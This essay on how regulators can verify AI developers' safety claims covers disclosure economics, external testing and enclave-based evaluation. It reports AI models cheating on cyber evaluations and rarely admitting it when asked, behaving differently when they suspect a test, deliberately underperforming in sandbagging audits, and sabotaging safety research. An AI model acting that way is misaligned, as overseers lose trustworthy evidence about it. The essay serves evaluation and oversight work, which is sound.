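The developer with a score of 50 had nothing to gain from disclosing at the start, when the regulator rated every silent model at 50. It discloses later because the safer developers have already done so, which lowers the average of those still silent. By the end, the regulator knows every score, including that of the one developer that never disclosed. If the rule has a single pass mark instead of a rating, every developer that would pass proves it, so the regulator can infer that a silent developer would fail.

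Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) models a salesman who can withhold facts but cannot misstate them. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. The paper names regulated firms and their regulators as another case.

Milgrom also worked out what happens if the buyer can take in only some of the facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. So if a developer ran 40 comparable hacking tests and published ten, the regulator should assume the other 30 went no better than the worst of the ten. But the regulator can do this only if it knows there were 40. A list of every test the developer ran, even without results, might therefore be more useful to the regulator than an eleventh result.

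### Where the argument fails

Grossman assumes that the seller knows what is in the box, and that disclosing it and checking the disclosure both cost almost nothing. In Milgrom's main model, the buyer can even check the statement "I have reported everything I know". A regulator usually can't check that statement when an AI developer makes it, which is the completeness problem that Brundage and colleagues described.

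Disclosure can also be expensive, a case Verrecchia analysed in a 1983 paper. As Zhu explains in slides on that paper, the cost creates a threshold, and a manager discloses only information above it.

Suppose that giving up its secrets is as bad for each of the five developers as losing 25 points of rating. The developer with 90 still discloses, because that leaves it with 65 instead of the 50 it would get by staying silent. The developer with 70 also discloses, which leaves it with 45 instead of 40. The developer with 50 stays silent, because disclosing would leave it with 25 instead of 30. The process stops there, so the silent group includes a middling developer as well as the two worst. If secrecy were worth 45 points, even the developer with 90 would stay silent, and the regulator would learn nothing from anyone's silence.

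This may understate the problem, because some developers probably lose more than others by disclosing. The developer with the best methods has the most to lose by revealing them, and may also have the best safety work. Zhu notes that the loss could shrink over time, which would lower the threshold. A developer may not mind explaining last year's model once its successor is on sale, but the regulator has to decide at launch, when the secrets are worth most. The regulator could also reduce the loss, for example by letting the verifier inspect the model on the developer's premises. More developers would then disclose, and the silence of the rest would reveal more.

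Grossman suggested that sellers offer a warranty when a product's quality is too costly to describe or check. A buyer cannot easily judge how well a car was built but can tell when it breaks down, so a manufacturer that refuses to cover breakdowns reveals that its cars are poorly built. Similarly, a developer that will not show its internals could promise to pay for the damage from any cyberattack that its model made possible. This promise would be worth less than a car warranty, because investigators may never find out which model an attacker used, and the damage from an attack on a power grid could exceed what the developer is able to pay.

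The argument also fails if the developer may have nothing to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Dye examines why managers withhold information even when it has no commercial value to rivals. One answer is that outsiders cannot tell whether the manager has the information.

Suppose there are 100 developers, with 20 at each of the five scores. Disclosure is free, but only half of the developers at each score have run the test. The 50 who have not run it must stay silent, and their models average 50. Those who ran it and got 10 or 30 also stay silent, which lowers the average for the whole silent group to about 41, so everyone who knows their score is 50 or more discloses. Of the 70 silent developers, 20 are hiding a bad result and 50 have no result, and the regulator cannot tell them apart.

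The regulator could ask each developer whether it has run the test, and punish false answers. But if it penalises developers for hiding results and not for failing to test, they have a reason not to test their models. It would do better to require the test as well.

### How likely is a silent system to be safe?

A regulator will rarely know the exact spread of scores, but it may have a rough idea of how many systems are safe and how many of the safe ones disclose. Write *p* for the share of systems that are safe and *d* for the share of safe systems whose developers prove it. If no developer of an unsafe system can produce convincing proof, then by Bayes' rule

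P(safe, given silence) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

Suppose that 90% of systems are safe, and that developers disclose the internals of half the safe systems and none of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 systems, developers stay silent about 45 safe ones and 10 unsafe ones. A system whose developer stays silent is therefore safe with probability 45/55, or about 82%. If only 40% of systems are safe and developers still disclose half of those, the probability is 20/80, or 25%.

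Silence halves the odds that a system is safe in both cases, from 9:1 to 4.5:1 in the first and from 2:3 to 1:3 in the second. The results differ because the starting odds were different. A regulator that treated every silent system as unsafe would be wrong about four times out of five in the first case and one time in four in the second.

How much a regulator can infer from a developer's silence also depends on whether other developers disclose. If 90% of systems are safe, and 95% of the safe ones but none of the unsafe ones disclose, a silent system has only a 31% chance of being safe. If nobody discloses, the chance stays at 90%. A company's refusal to disclose is therefore a bad sign when the rest of the industry is open, but not when everyone refuses.

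These figures depend on *p*, which nobody knows for a new generation of models. A developer and a regulator may disagree about what a refusal means because they have different estimates of how common dangerous models are.

### The Glomar response

An organisation with a "neither confirm nor deny" (NCND) policy deliberately makes its silence uninformative. The best-known example in American law concerns a CIA ship, the Hughes Glomar Explorer. According to OGIS's *NCND/Glomar* (2024), a guide from an office of the US National Archives, the CIA had the ship built to recover a sunken Soviet submarine from the Pacific, with a cover story about mining the seabed. After the press exposed the operation in 1975, the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked for the CIA's records of its attempts to stop the media from publishing the story, and the agency refused to say whether any such records existed. Lawyers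 still call such a refusal a "Glomar response".

In *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit accepted that a judge might have to examine secret evidence in private to decide whether the agency was justified in refusing to confirm or deny that records existed. But the agency first had to explain its refusal in public, in as much detail as possible, so that Phillippi could challenge the explanation, and the court sent the case back for it to do so. By then the government had retreated from its original position because of what it had disclosed in a Los Angeles tax case, and in 1977 the Carter administration dropped the refusal.

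The response only works if the agency gives it every time. The Department of Justice's *Privacy "Glomarization"* (1986) uses the example of requests for investigation files on named people. If an agency answers "no records" to nine requests and refuses to confirm or deny on the tenth, it reveals that the tenth person has a file. In the formula, a uniform policy makes silence equally likely for safe and unsafe systems, so the regulator's estimate does not change.

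An agency can also lose the right to give a Glomar response, which neither confirms nor denies that records exist, by acknowledging the records itself. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, reported in *Federal Appeals Court Rejects "Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Defense for Government Secrecy* (2013) that the CIA had lost this right over drone strikes because it had acknowledged having such records. In another case, the National Security Agency kept the right despite widespread press reports because it had acknowledged nothing itself. OGIS adds that the earlier disclosure must match the requested information almost exactly, and that leaks do not count. The CIA also lists on its website ten subjects on which it will always refuse to confirm or deny, which makes it harder to infer anything from a particular refusal.

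No AI developer appears to have a uniform policy of this kind. The big ones publish test results and advertise what their models can do at every launch, which such a policy would rule out. If a company has published hacking scores for nine models and declines to comment on the tenth, the regulator can draw the same conclusion as in the Justice Department's example. Developers that publish almost nothing, such as Midjourney in the 2025 Index, come closer in practice, because a regulator can learn little from their silence about how one model differs from the others. But publishing little does not commit them to giving the same answer about every model, and they could start talking as soon as they had a result worth advertising.

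A developer could adopt a real "neither confirm nor deny" (NCND) policy, but it would have to do so before it knew the results, because adopting the policy afterwards would hint at what they were. It would also have to stop advertising its good scores. The US Navy can refuse to say which of its ships carry nuclear weapons because it doesn't need customers, but an AI company that refused to say what its products can do would have trouble finding them.

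### How people read silence

The disclosure argument also works only if the audience is suspicious of silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested in the laboratory whether people are suspicious enough. A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a receiver or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. In theory, senders should show every number above 1, and receivers should take silence to mean 1.

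The senders showed their high numbers and withheld their low ones. How much they withheld depended on what they expected the receivers to guess, and on average those expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses.

If senders in this game withheld every 1 and 2 and showed the rest, the average withheld number would be 1.5. If receivers instead guess 2.5 when a sender is silent, a sender with a 2 does better by staying silent.

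A regulator's staff know more about AI than the players in a laboratory game know about their opponents, and they can take longer to decide. But they get less of the feedback that made players more suspicious. They may review only a few frontier models a year, and might never find out that a developer whose model they admitted had hidden a bad result. If developers know a regulator tends to give them the benefit of the doubt, they will withhold more.

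People can also be too suspicious. US agencies give Glomar responses about investigation files partly because, as OGIS explains, the public tends to think badly of anyone named in such a file, even though that person may be a witness rather than a suspect.

### When an adverse inference is justified

An adverse inference treats a refusal to show evidence as a sign that the evidence is bad. The inference is strongest when a developer admits that it has the test results, has published the same kind of results for its earlier models, and turns down an offer to show the new ones in confidence. Such a developer could easily disclose the evidence, so few harmless explanations for its silence remain. The inference is much weaker if the developer's government has forbidden disclosure, or if the regulator demands the model's weights but has nowhere safe to keep them. If the developer never ran the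 test, a regulator can infer little about the model from its silence, but may learn something about the developer.

How much a regulator loses by acting on the inference depends on how many silent systems are safe. In the earlier example, 90 of 100 systems are safe and developers have proved 45 of them safe. A regulator that refuses all 55 silent systems keeps out 10 unsafe ones and 45 safe ones. This is worth doing only if admitting one unsafe system does more than 4.5 times as much harm as admitting one safe system does good. That may well be true of a model that could help an amateur attack a power grid, but it probably isn't true of one that sometimes gives bad tax advice. If only 40 of the 100 systems were safe and developers had proved half of those safe, the regulator would refuse 20 safe systems to keep out 60 unsafe ones. Refusal would then be worthwhile if admitting an unsafe system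 did more than a third as much harm as admitting a safe one did good.

These calculations leave out how developers would react. If the regulator announces in advance that it will count silence against them, some developers of safe systems will disclose. Suppose 30 of the 45 do. The regulator then refuses 15 safe systems to keep out the 10 unsafe ones, which is justified if the harm from each unsafe system is only 1.5 times the good from each safe one. The 15 developers who stay silent are likely to be those who value their secrets more than access to the market, or who are not free to disclose.

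A regulator has the most need to treat a developer's refusal to disclose a model's internals as evidence of danger under an open default like the EU's, and may be tempted to do so. Under a closed default, it can keep the model out without calling it unsafe, which is fairer to the developer's reputation.

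## What testing from outside can establish

A regulator that can infer little from a developer's silence can still test the model, and the developer can agree to a black-box test without revealing its weights, code or records. If the model does something the developer said it couldn't, the test can disprove that claim within a day, but a test in which the model doesn't do it is much harder to interpret.

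### A hacking test from start to finish

The verifier starts by choosing tasks that stand in for the harm it is worried about. AISI often uses a "cyber range", a simulated computer network for the model to attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest range so far, which imitates a company that does sensitive research. AISI did not plant a way into this network. In easier ranges, the designers do plant one, which makes progress simple to score but means the model only has to find that route.

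The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a system can give. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), each model started with a computer on the network and no passwords, and its only objective was to take control of the research section. AISI gave no hints. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write.

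Scoring was fairly simple because the model either recovered one specific secret or didn't. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

Scores can mislead if a model cheats by reaching the goal through a shortcut the rules don't allow. AISI put five leading models through 475 runs each and found that all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Some looked up answers online and others probed the evaluation software. When AISI asked the models about it, their answers acknowledged wrongdoing less than half the time. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts. Cheating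 makes a model look more capable than it is, so a developer can fairly dispute a bad result until someone has read the transcripts.

Last, the verifier compares the result with the threshold in the rule. The regulator in the hacking case wants to know whether a non-expert with the model could work as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so its result is only indirect evidence. The network also had no human defenders, some standard Windows protections were off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, if a model can break into a hardened network by itself, given only a goal, an amateur using it would need to do little, and a claim that it "cannot give substantial help" would be hard to defend.

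### What a clean result is worth

Outside tests can disprove a claim that a system cannot do something, because one successful demonstration is enough. Repeated trials can also show that an event is rare under stated conditions, but not that it would stay rare under others.

The earlier calculation for 300 failed attacks works for any number of trials, and for safety claims too. Suppose the verifier makes *n* independent attempts to get harmful help with the safeguards on, and the safeguards stop every one. The largest failure rate *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of such a run is

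*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The verifier can then say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. With 300 clean trials that is 1%, which would allow 10,000 failures in a million uses. A single failure among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

The table gives the bound for other numbers of trials. Its last column assumes that each trial costs $168, the median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy. The approximation is slightly too pessimistic for small *n*, so the first two rows use the exact formula.

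| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses | Cost at $168 a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | about 220,000 | $2,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | about 95,000 | $5,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | $50,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | $500,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | $500 million |

Short questions cost far less than $168, so a verifier can afford thousands of them. It can't afford that many long, realistic attack attempts, which matter most for the hacking claim.

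A regulator needs only a few runs to learn that a model is dangerous, but hundreds or thousands to become fairly sure that a behavior is rare. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, succeeded in all 12 of its attempts at Zero Energy, which means, with 95% confidence, that its true success rate is at least 78%.

The bound also depends on the trials being independent. If a verifier asks 30 questions ten times each, and the model nearly always responds to the same question the same way, the effective number of trials is closer to 30 than 300.

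A more serious problem is that the bound applies only to uses that resemble the test. Suppose the safeguards fail half the time on requests phrased in one unusual way, and one request in 1,000 has that phrasing. The overall failure rate is 0.05%, and 300 randomly chosen requests would produce no failures about 86% of the time. The verifier's 1% bound would be correct, but an attacker who discovered the weakness and used only that phrasing would succeed half the time. If others learned of it and a tenth of all requests came to use that phrasing, the overall rate would reach 5%, five times the bound, without any change to the model. Tests of ordinary products such as bricks and brake pads have the same limitation, but buyers of those products don't search for conditions that make them fail.

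### When the verifier doesn't get the best out of the system

A low score may reflect a weak test. AISI capped one set of hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, explains that the capped scores understate what the models can do, and that recent models gain most from a larger token budget. AISI has used up to 100 million tokens in other experiments.

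Zero Energy illustrates how large the error can be. The median successful run used about 29 times as many tokens as that cap, and even the fastest cost roughly $50, which is more than 20 million tokens at the same price per token. A verifier that had stopped GPT-6.2 Astra at 2.5 million tokens would almost certainly have recorded 12 failures in 12 attempts. Using the formula above, it would then have put the model's success rate at no more than 22%, when the real rate with a full budget is at least 78%. The calculation would have been statistically sound, but only for runs stopped at the cap.

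How performance changes with effort is therefore better evidence than a single score. A chart in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* shows that on "The Last Ones", an easier AISI range with 32 steps, older models such as GPT-4o stop improving early, while the newest ones keep improving past a million tokens. A claim that a model is unable to do a task becomes more believable if the model stops improving well before the budget runs out. If it is still improving when the budget runs out, the result mostly reflects how much the verifier could spend.

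Developers control some of what good elicitation requires. Charnock and colleagues note that usage limits on a commercial service can prevent a verifier from running enough trials to get a statistically meaningful result, and that a model's written reasoning helps a verifier tell a refusal from a lack of skill. A developer could grant "black-box access" and still make a low score likely by hiding the reasoning and slowing the connection.

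More testing effort can only raise the measured ability. Engadget quotes AISI's view that its Zero Energy results are a minimum and that the models can probably do more. Help Net Security adds that better tools, bigger budgets or a human steering the model could improve the results. So a regulator can rely on a high score from a mediocre test, but not on a low score.

### Systems that recognise a test

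A model may also behave differently because it has worked out that someone is testing it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

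A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving better because of it. But a figure that high leaves a verifier with almost no trials for comparison in which the model didn't suspect a test. If the same share held in a test with 300 clean trials, only 12 would show the model acting without that suspicion, and 12 clean trials allow a failure rate of up to 22%. The other 288 would support a claim about how the model behaves when it thinks someone may be checking.

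To measure how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour, Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model during tests for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Removing the passages in which o3 speculated about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, according to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). The ordinary test had therefore caught only a little over half of the misbehaviour. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. These results come from one older model in one set of scenarios, so the ratio can't be assumed to hold for Mythos 5.2, but they show that the effect can be large enough to change a verdict.

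Reading the model's reasoning won't catch every case where it is aware of being evaluated. Anthropic wrote that an earlier model, Mythos 5, had significant awareness of being evaluated and did not always put it into words.

Test awareness most weakens claims about how a system will choose to behave. AISI tests some of these claims by having a model act as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, to see whether it sabotages safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to four models and also studied whether the models could tell an evaluation from real deployment. Claims that a model can't do something are less affected, because awareness lowers a model's score only if the model deliberately holds back. A model that breaks into a network in 12 out of 12 attempts isn't holding back enough to change the result.

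### Whether the public gets the model that was tested

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second place in the Chatbot Arena ranking. That place belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, which people could not download. When the ranking's operators added the downloadable version, it came 32nd. They said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model. Outsiders found the discrepancy within days, largely because the released model's weights were public and anyone could compare the two versions. They would have had much less evidence if the model had been closed.

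Differences between versions are common and usually innocent, because developers keep training a model while outsiders test it. On a range called "The Last Ones", AISI saw one version of Claude Mythos Preview succeed in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the later version also solved a second range, a simulated industrial control system, which the earlier one had never solved. The tested version can also be stronger than the released one. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. This kind of mismatch is safer when testing is used to show that a model can't do something, because the public gets the weaker model.

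Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several ways a verifier might detect a switch from the answers alone. Classifiers trained to tell a model's text from that of a compressed copy, which stores its weights with less precision to save money, were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The same approach had told unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy. A statistical test that compares two batches of text also failed when the provider mixed the two models. When the compressed copy wrote only 20% of the answers, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would have flagged an honest one.

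Cai and colleagues also describe a provider that recognises well-known test questions and sends only those to the genuine model. A verifier that reuses published questions would not detect this. The remedy is to ask new questions that look like ordinary use, from accounts the provider can't link to the verifier.

Methods have improved since then. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, scores how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. The method first corrects for any shift shared by all the scores, because honest providers run the same model with different settings, which shifts them all. It then counts the answers that remain very surprising and compares the count with what honest settings produce. An audit takes 200 requests and costs less than $0.16 in fees. When another model wrote 10% of the answers, the method detected this at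 least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It wrongly flagged the 26 honest services in the study at most 6.9% of the time.

The method did badly when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform, and the audit used normal user settings. In this case, which a regulator would care about, it essentially never caught a 10% substitution and caught a 25% substitution only 7% of the time. Neighbouring versions can produce very similar text.

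Neither study's method applies directly to a secret model. API-TAIL needs the weights of the advertised model to calculate its scores, and a closed developer won't supply them. The batch comparison needs only text, so a verifier could save the answers from its own test and later compare them with the public service's answers. But the verifier will often have tested with safeguards off, while the public service has them on, and that difference alone could make the answers seem to come from a different model. Both studies also look for cheap substitutes, because customers worry about overpaying. A regulator has more reason to worry that a developer will submit a weaker version than the one it sells. It can guard against that fairly well by repeating the dangerous-capability test on the released product, or by asking for cryptographic or hardware proof of which model ran.

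### What deeper access has added

The best-known case for giving auditors access to a model's internals is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, published in 2024 by Stephen Casper and colleagues. They argued that auditors who could reach the weights and internal activity could mount stronger attacks, interpret the model and train it further. Their evidence at the time came mostly from research on open models. Later evidence, from conditions closer to real evaluations, is mixed.

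*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the most careful test, a game between two teams. One team prepared five models. Two performed below their real ability unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators. The second team had 160 person-hours to find the two underperforming models by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are small detectors trained on a model's internal activity. It found one of them but also accused all three harmless models, so it classified one model out of five correctly, while coin flips would have averaged 2.5.

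The probes detected deception in a model that black-box methods had missed, but the odd habits also triggered them, and the team couldn't tell which readings to trust. The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct example of a task restored the full performance of both hidden models. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

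This result is more useful to a regulator checking a claim of inability than the score suggests. The regulator only needs to know how able the model is after training, not whether it was hiding its ability. Training access through an interface would be enough for that, and the developer could keep the weights. However, the training worked only when the example came from the same kind of task the model was failing on purpose. All the models also derived from one open model, and Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hold back for their own reasons.

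Examining a model's internals has helped more with test awareness. According to Apollo Research, internal readouts from Mythos Preview showed unspoken awareness of being tested 6.5% of the time, while the model mentioned it only 0.8% of the time. Anthropic also suppressed the internal signals associated with being tested, in that model and in Opus 4.6, and found that some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, which no black-box test could have shown. But Anthropic did this work on its own models, so it shows the value of internal access but not what outsiders have done with it. Apollo also has an interest here, since it is an evaluator asking developers to give evaluators more access.

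Internal readings still leave much unresolved. Anthropic's automated review of Mythos 5.2 found that in 43% of audit transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company hardly estimates how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. A regulator can tell from the 43% figure that the tests have a problem, but not how much worse the model would behave outside them.

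Each extra kind of access also reveals some of what the developer keeps secret. Charnock and colleagues note that even output probabilities, which a verifier can use to make its measurements less noisy, can let it work out details of the model's architecture. Tlaie and Farrell compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. That seems fair when testing for hidden motives or secret triggers, but is less fair for hacking, where the damage is visible from outside.

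### The reply in favour of outside tests

If a developer falsely claims that its model can't do something dangerous, an outside test may be all a regulator needs. Such tests are cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attempts on Zero Energy probably cost about $2,000 in total. A second laboratory with the same network could repeat the test to check the first laboratory's result, and a developer that disputes the result can ask for another run. Nobody has to interpret a probe or take the developer's word, and the developer doesn't have to reveal its secrets.

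Outside tests can reveal bad behaviour as well as ability. AISI found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6, but cautioned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios. Such a finding is useful even if the models suspected they were being tested, because that suspicion would more likely have hidden the misbehaviour than caused it.

This reply is convincing when the developer's claim is false. It helps a developer whose claim is true much less, since testing gives only a bound that depends on the budget, the tasks and the version tested. It also relies on developers granting access that ordinary customers can't buy, as when AISI ran Zero Energy on models with their cyber safeguards off. If a developer refused even this access, the regulator could test only the safeguarded product.

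A good test takes much more work to build than to run. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but two models did before the end of the year.

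## Proving a claim without revealing the model

The verifier has secrets to protect too, because a test that took five months to build loses much of its value once a developer has trained on it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites strong evidence from Xu and others that test questions had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models. If a verifier sends its questions through the developer's ordinary service, the developer can read them. If the developer sends its weights to the verifier, it risks losing the product. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect the evaluator's privacy especially poorly.

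### The information barrier

Nuclear disarmament poses a similar problem. A state that dismantles a warhead wants others to believe it has done so, but it can't let foreign inspectors study the design. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear-armed states from helping other countries build weapons, so showing a warhead to inspectors from a non-nuclear country to verify its dismantlement could violate the treaty.

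An information barrier is meant to let inspectors check a claim without seeing the underlying measurements. As the UK government describes it, the barrier processes data from a measuring device and shows inspectors only the result, such as a green or red light.

Britain and Norway tried the idea in what Hoibraten (2011) called the first collaboration between a nuclear-armed and a non-nuclear state on verifying warhead dismantlement. They swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed host and Britain sending the inspectors. In June 2009 the teams tested two prototype barriers at a mock dismantlement site in Norway (UK-Norway Initiative, 2010). The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom Norway Initiative further research* (2015) records that work on the barrier was still going on years later.

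The two countries designed the prototypes together because each side has to trust the box. The inspectors need to know that the green light doesn't come on for everything, and the host needs to know that the box doesn't store or transmit what it measures. Whoever builds the box could rig it, and the host won't let inspectors take apart a box that has just measured a warhead. As a partial remedy, the host can supply ten identical boxes. The inspectors pick one at random to use and take the other nine home to dismantle. If the host rigged one box, the inspectors would have a one-in-ten chance of picking it for the measurement.

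In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston describe a way to check a warhead without making a secret measurement. The inspectors send neutrons through a warhead they already accept as genuine and through the one they are checking, and detectors behind each count the neutrons that get through. Before the measurement, the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring the total to a number both sides have agreed on.

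Suppose the agreed total is 1,000 and a genuine warhead lets 400 neutrons through to one of the detectors. The host loads that detector with 600. With a genuine warhead, every detector then reads about 1,000, so the readings contain no information about the design. A fake that lets 500 neutrons through would give 1,100. The host could try to hide the fake by loading 500 instead, but the inspectors decide at random which set of detectors goes behind which object. If the doctored set ends up behind the genuine warhead, that detector reads 900. The cheating goes undetected half the time in one round, and about one time in 1,000 over ten rounds.

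The detectors can be simple vessels in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, with no electronics to tamper with. Both sides can examine them afterwards because the totals aren't secret. But the method shows only that two objects are alike, so the inspectors still need one warhead they trust, perhaps one they picked at random from a deployed missile.

### Evaluation in a secure facility

The simplest equivalent for AI is a locked room where the developer loads its weights onto machines with no internet connection. The verifier's staff bring their tests into the room, and only a written conclusion leaves it. In the hacking case, the regulator's staff could have full white-box access without holding a copy of the weights that they might lose.

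The developer has to trust the verifier's visiting staff, who will remember any architecture they see. The verifier has to trust that the model it tests on site is the one the developer sells and, if the machines belong to the developer, that nobody is recording the tests. The developer will want to check the report for secrets before it leaves the site, and could use that check to soften the findings unless the two sides agree on narrow rules for it.

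Cost is another weakness, since every evaluation needs people, travel and guarded machines. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) mentions secure facilities as one form of access, but argues that routine scrutiny will need infrastructure that scales. Secrecy concerns may be easier to settle. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that states let foreign inspectors near sensitive nuclear sites, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

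### Evaluation inside attested hardware

Some processors can create an enclave, a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave stops.

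The chip also computes a hash of the software in the enclave. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character of the original. The chip signs this fingerprint to produce an attestation. Before sending any secrets, each side checks that the fingerprint matches that of the software it agreed to. The developer then sends in encrypted weights, the verifier sends in encrypted questions, and the enclave releases only the agreed results.

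Google DeepMind announced the first such test with real secrets on both sides on 27 August 2026. The evaluators could not see the weights of the Gemini model, and Google could not see the questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, a non-profit institute that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on reserve questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards, and no model had processed them before. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

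*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, from the non-profit OpenMined, describes an earlier trial that involved staff from AISI and Anthropic but no real secrets. The trial ran GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, on five rows of a public biology dataset. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the trial helped to show which security features were still missing. The US standards agency NIST also collaborates with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' data.

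The 2026 pilot used a single Nvidia H100 processor, and Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of their method at less than 5%. Legal work and code review took more effort than the encryption. The team reported no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the method, not about Gemini.

Each side's code can also be secret, which makes it hard for the other side to approve. OpenMined's software lets a party hide parts of its code if the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Google's code for running Gemini didn't fit this scheme because it relied on proprietary functions that would have taken too much engineering to replace. AVERI agreed to go ahead with some code it could not inspect.

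An enclave protects its users if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't collude against them. In the pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation, so AVERI's questions were safe from Google partly because Google behaved well. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement required AVERI to trust Google more. In a real dispute, a regulator should probably insist on a cloud that the developer doesn't run.

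The chips' security can also fail. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted attestation keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD machines using less than $1,000 of equipment placed between the processor and its memory. Someone with such a key could forge an attestation. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so the risk depends heavily on who controls the building where it is kept.

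Model size is the other constraint. *Attestable Audits* (2025) compresses the model inside the trusted hardware and records the fingerprints of both versions, so that outsiders know which large model the small one came from. The audit results then apply to the compressed copy, which may be less capable than the original. Frontier models need many linked processors, and Trask and colleagues name supporting these as their next milestone. They only speculate about using enclaves for hacking tests. Their pilot only involved answering fixed prompts, which is much simpler than running Zero Energy.

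### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, without relying on a trusted chip. The verifier learns nothing about the weights beyond what the answer itself reveals.

The developer must first publish a commitment, which is a number or set of numbers calculated from the model's weights. The commitment doesn't reveal the weights, but it prevents the developer from swapping them later. A proof then lets the verifier check a claim about those weights without seeing them.

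A toy model has two secret weights, *a* = 2 and *b* = 3. It gives a danger score of *ax* + *by* to a question described by two numbers, *x* and *y*. A regulator will admit the model if its score for the question (1, 2) is below 10.

The developer picks a secret random number to mask each weight, here 4 and 5, and calculates

*A* = 2² × 3⁴ = 324 and *B* = 2³ × 3⁵ = 1,944.

It publishes only the remainders after dividing by 23, which are *A* = 2 and *B* = 12. These two numbers are the commitment.

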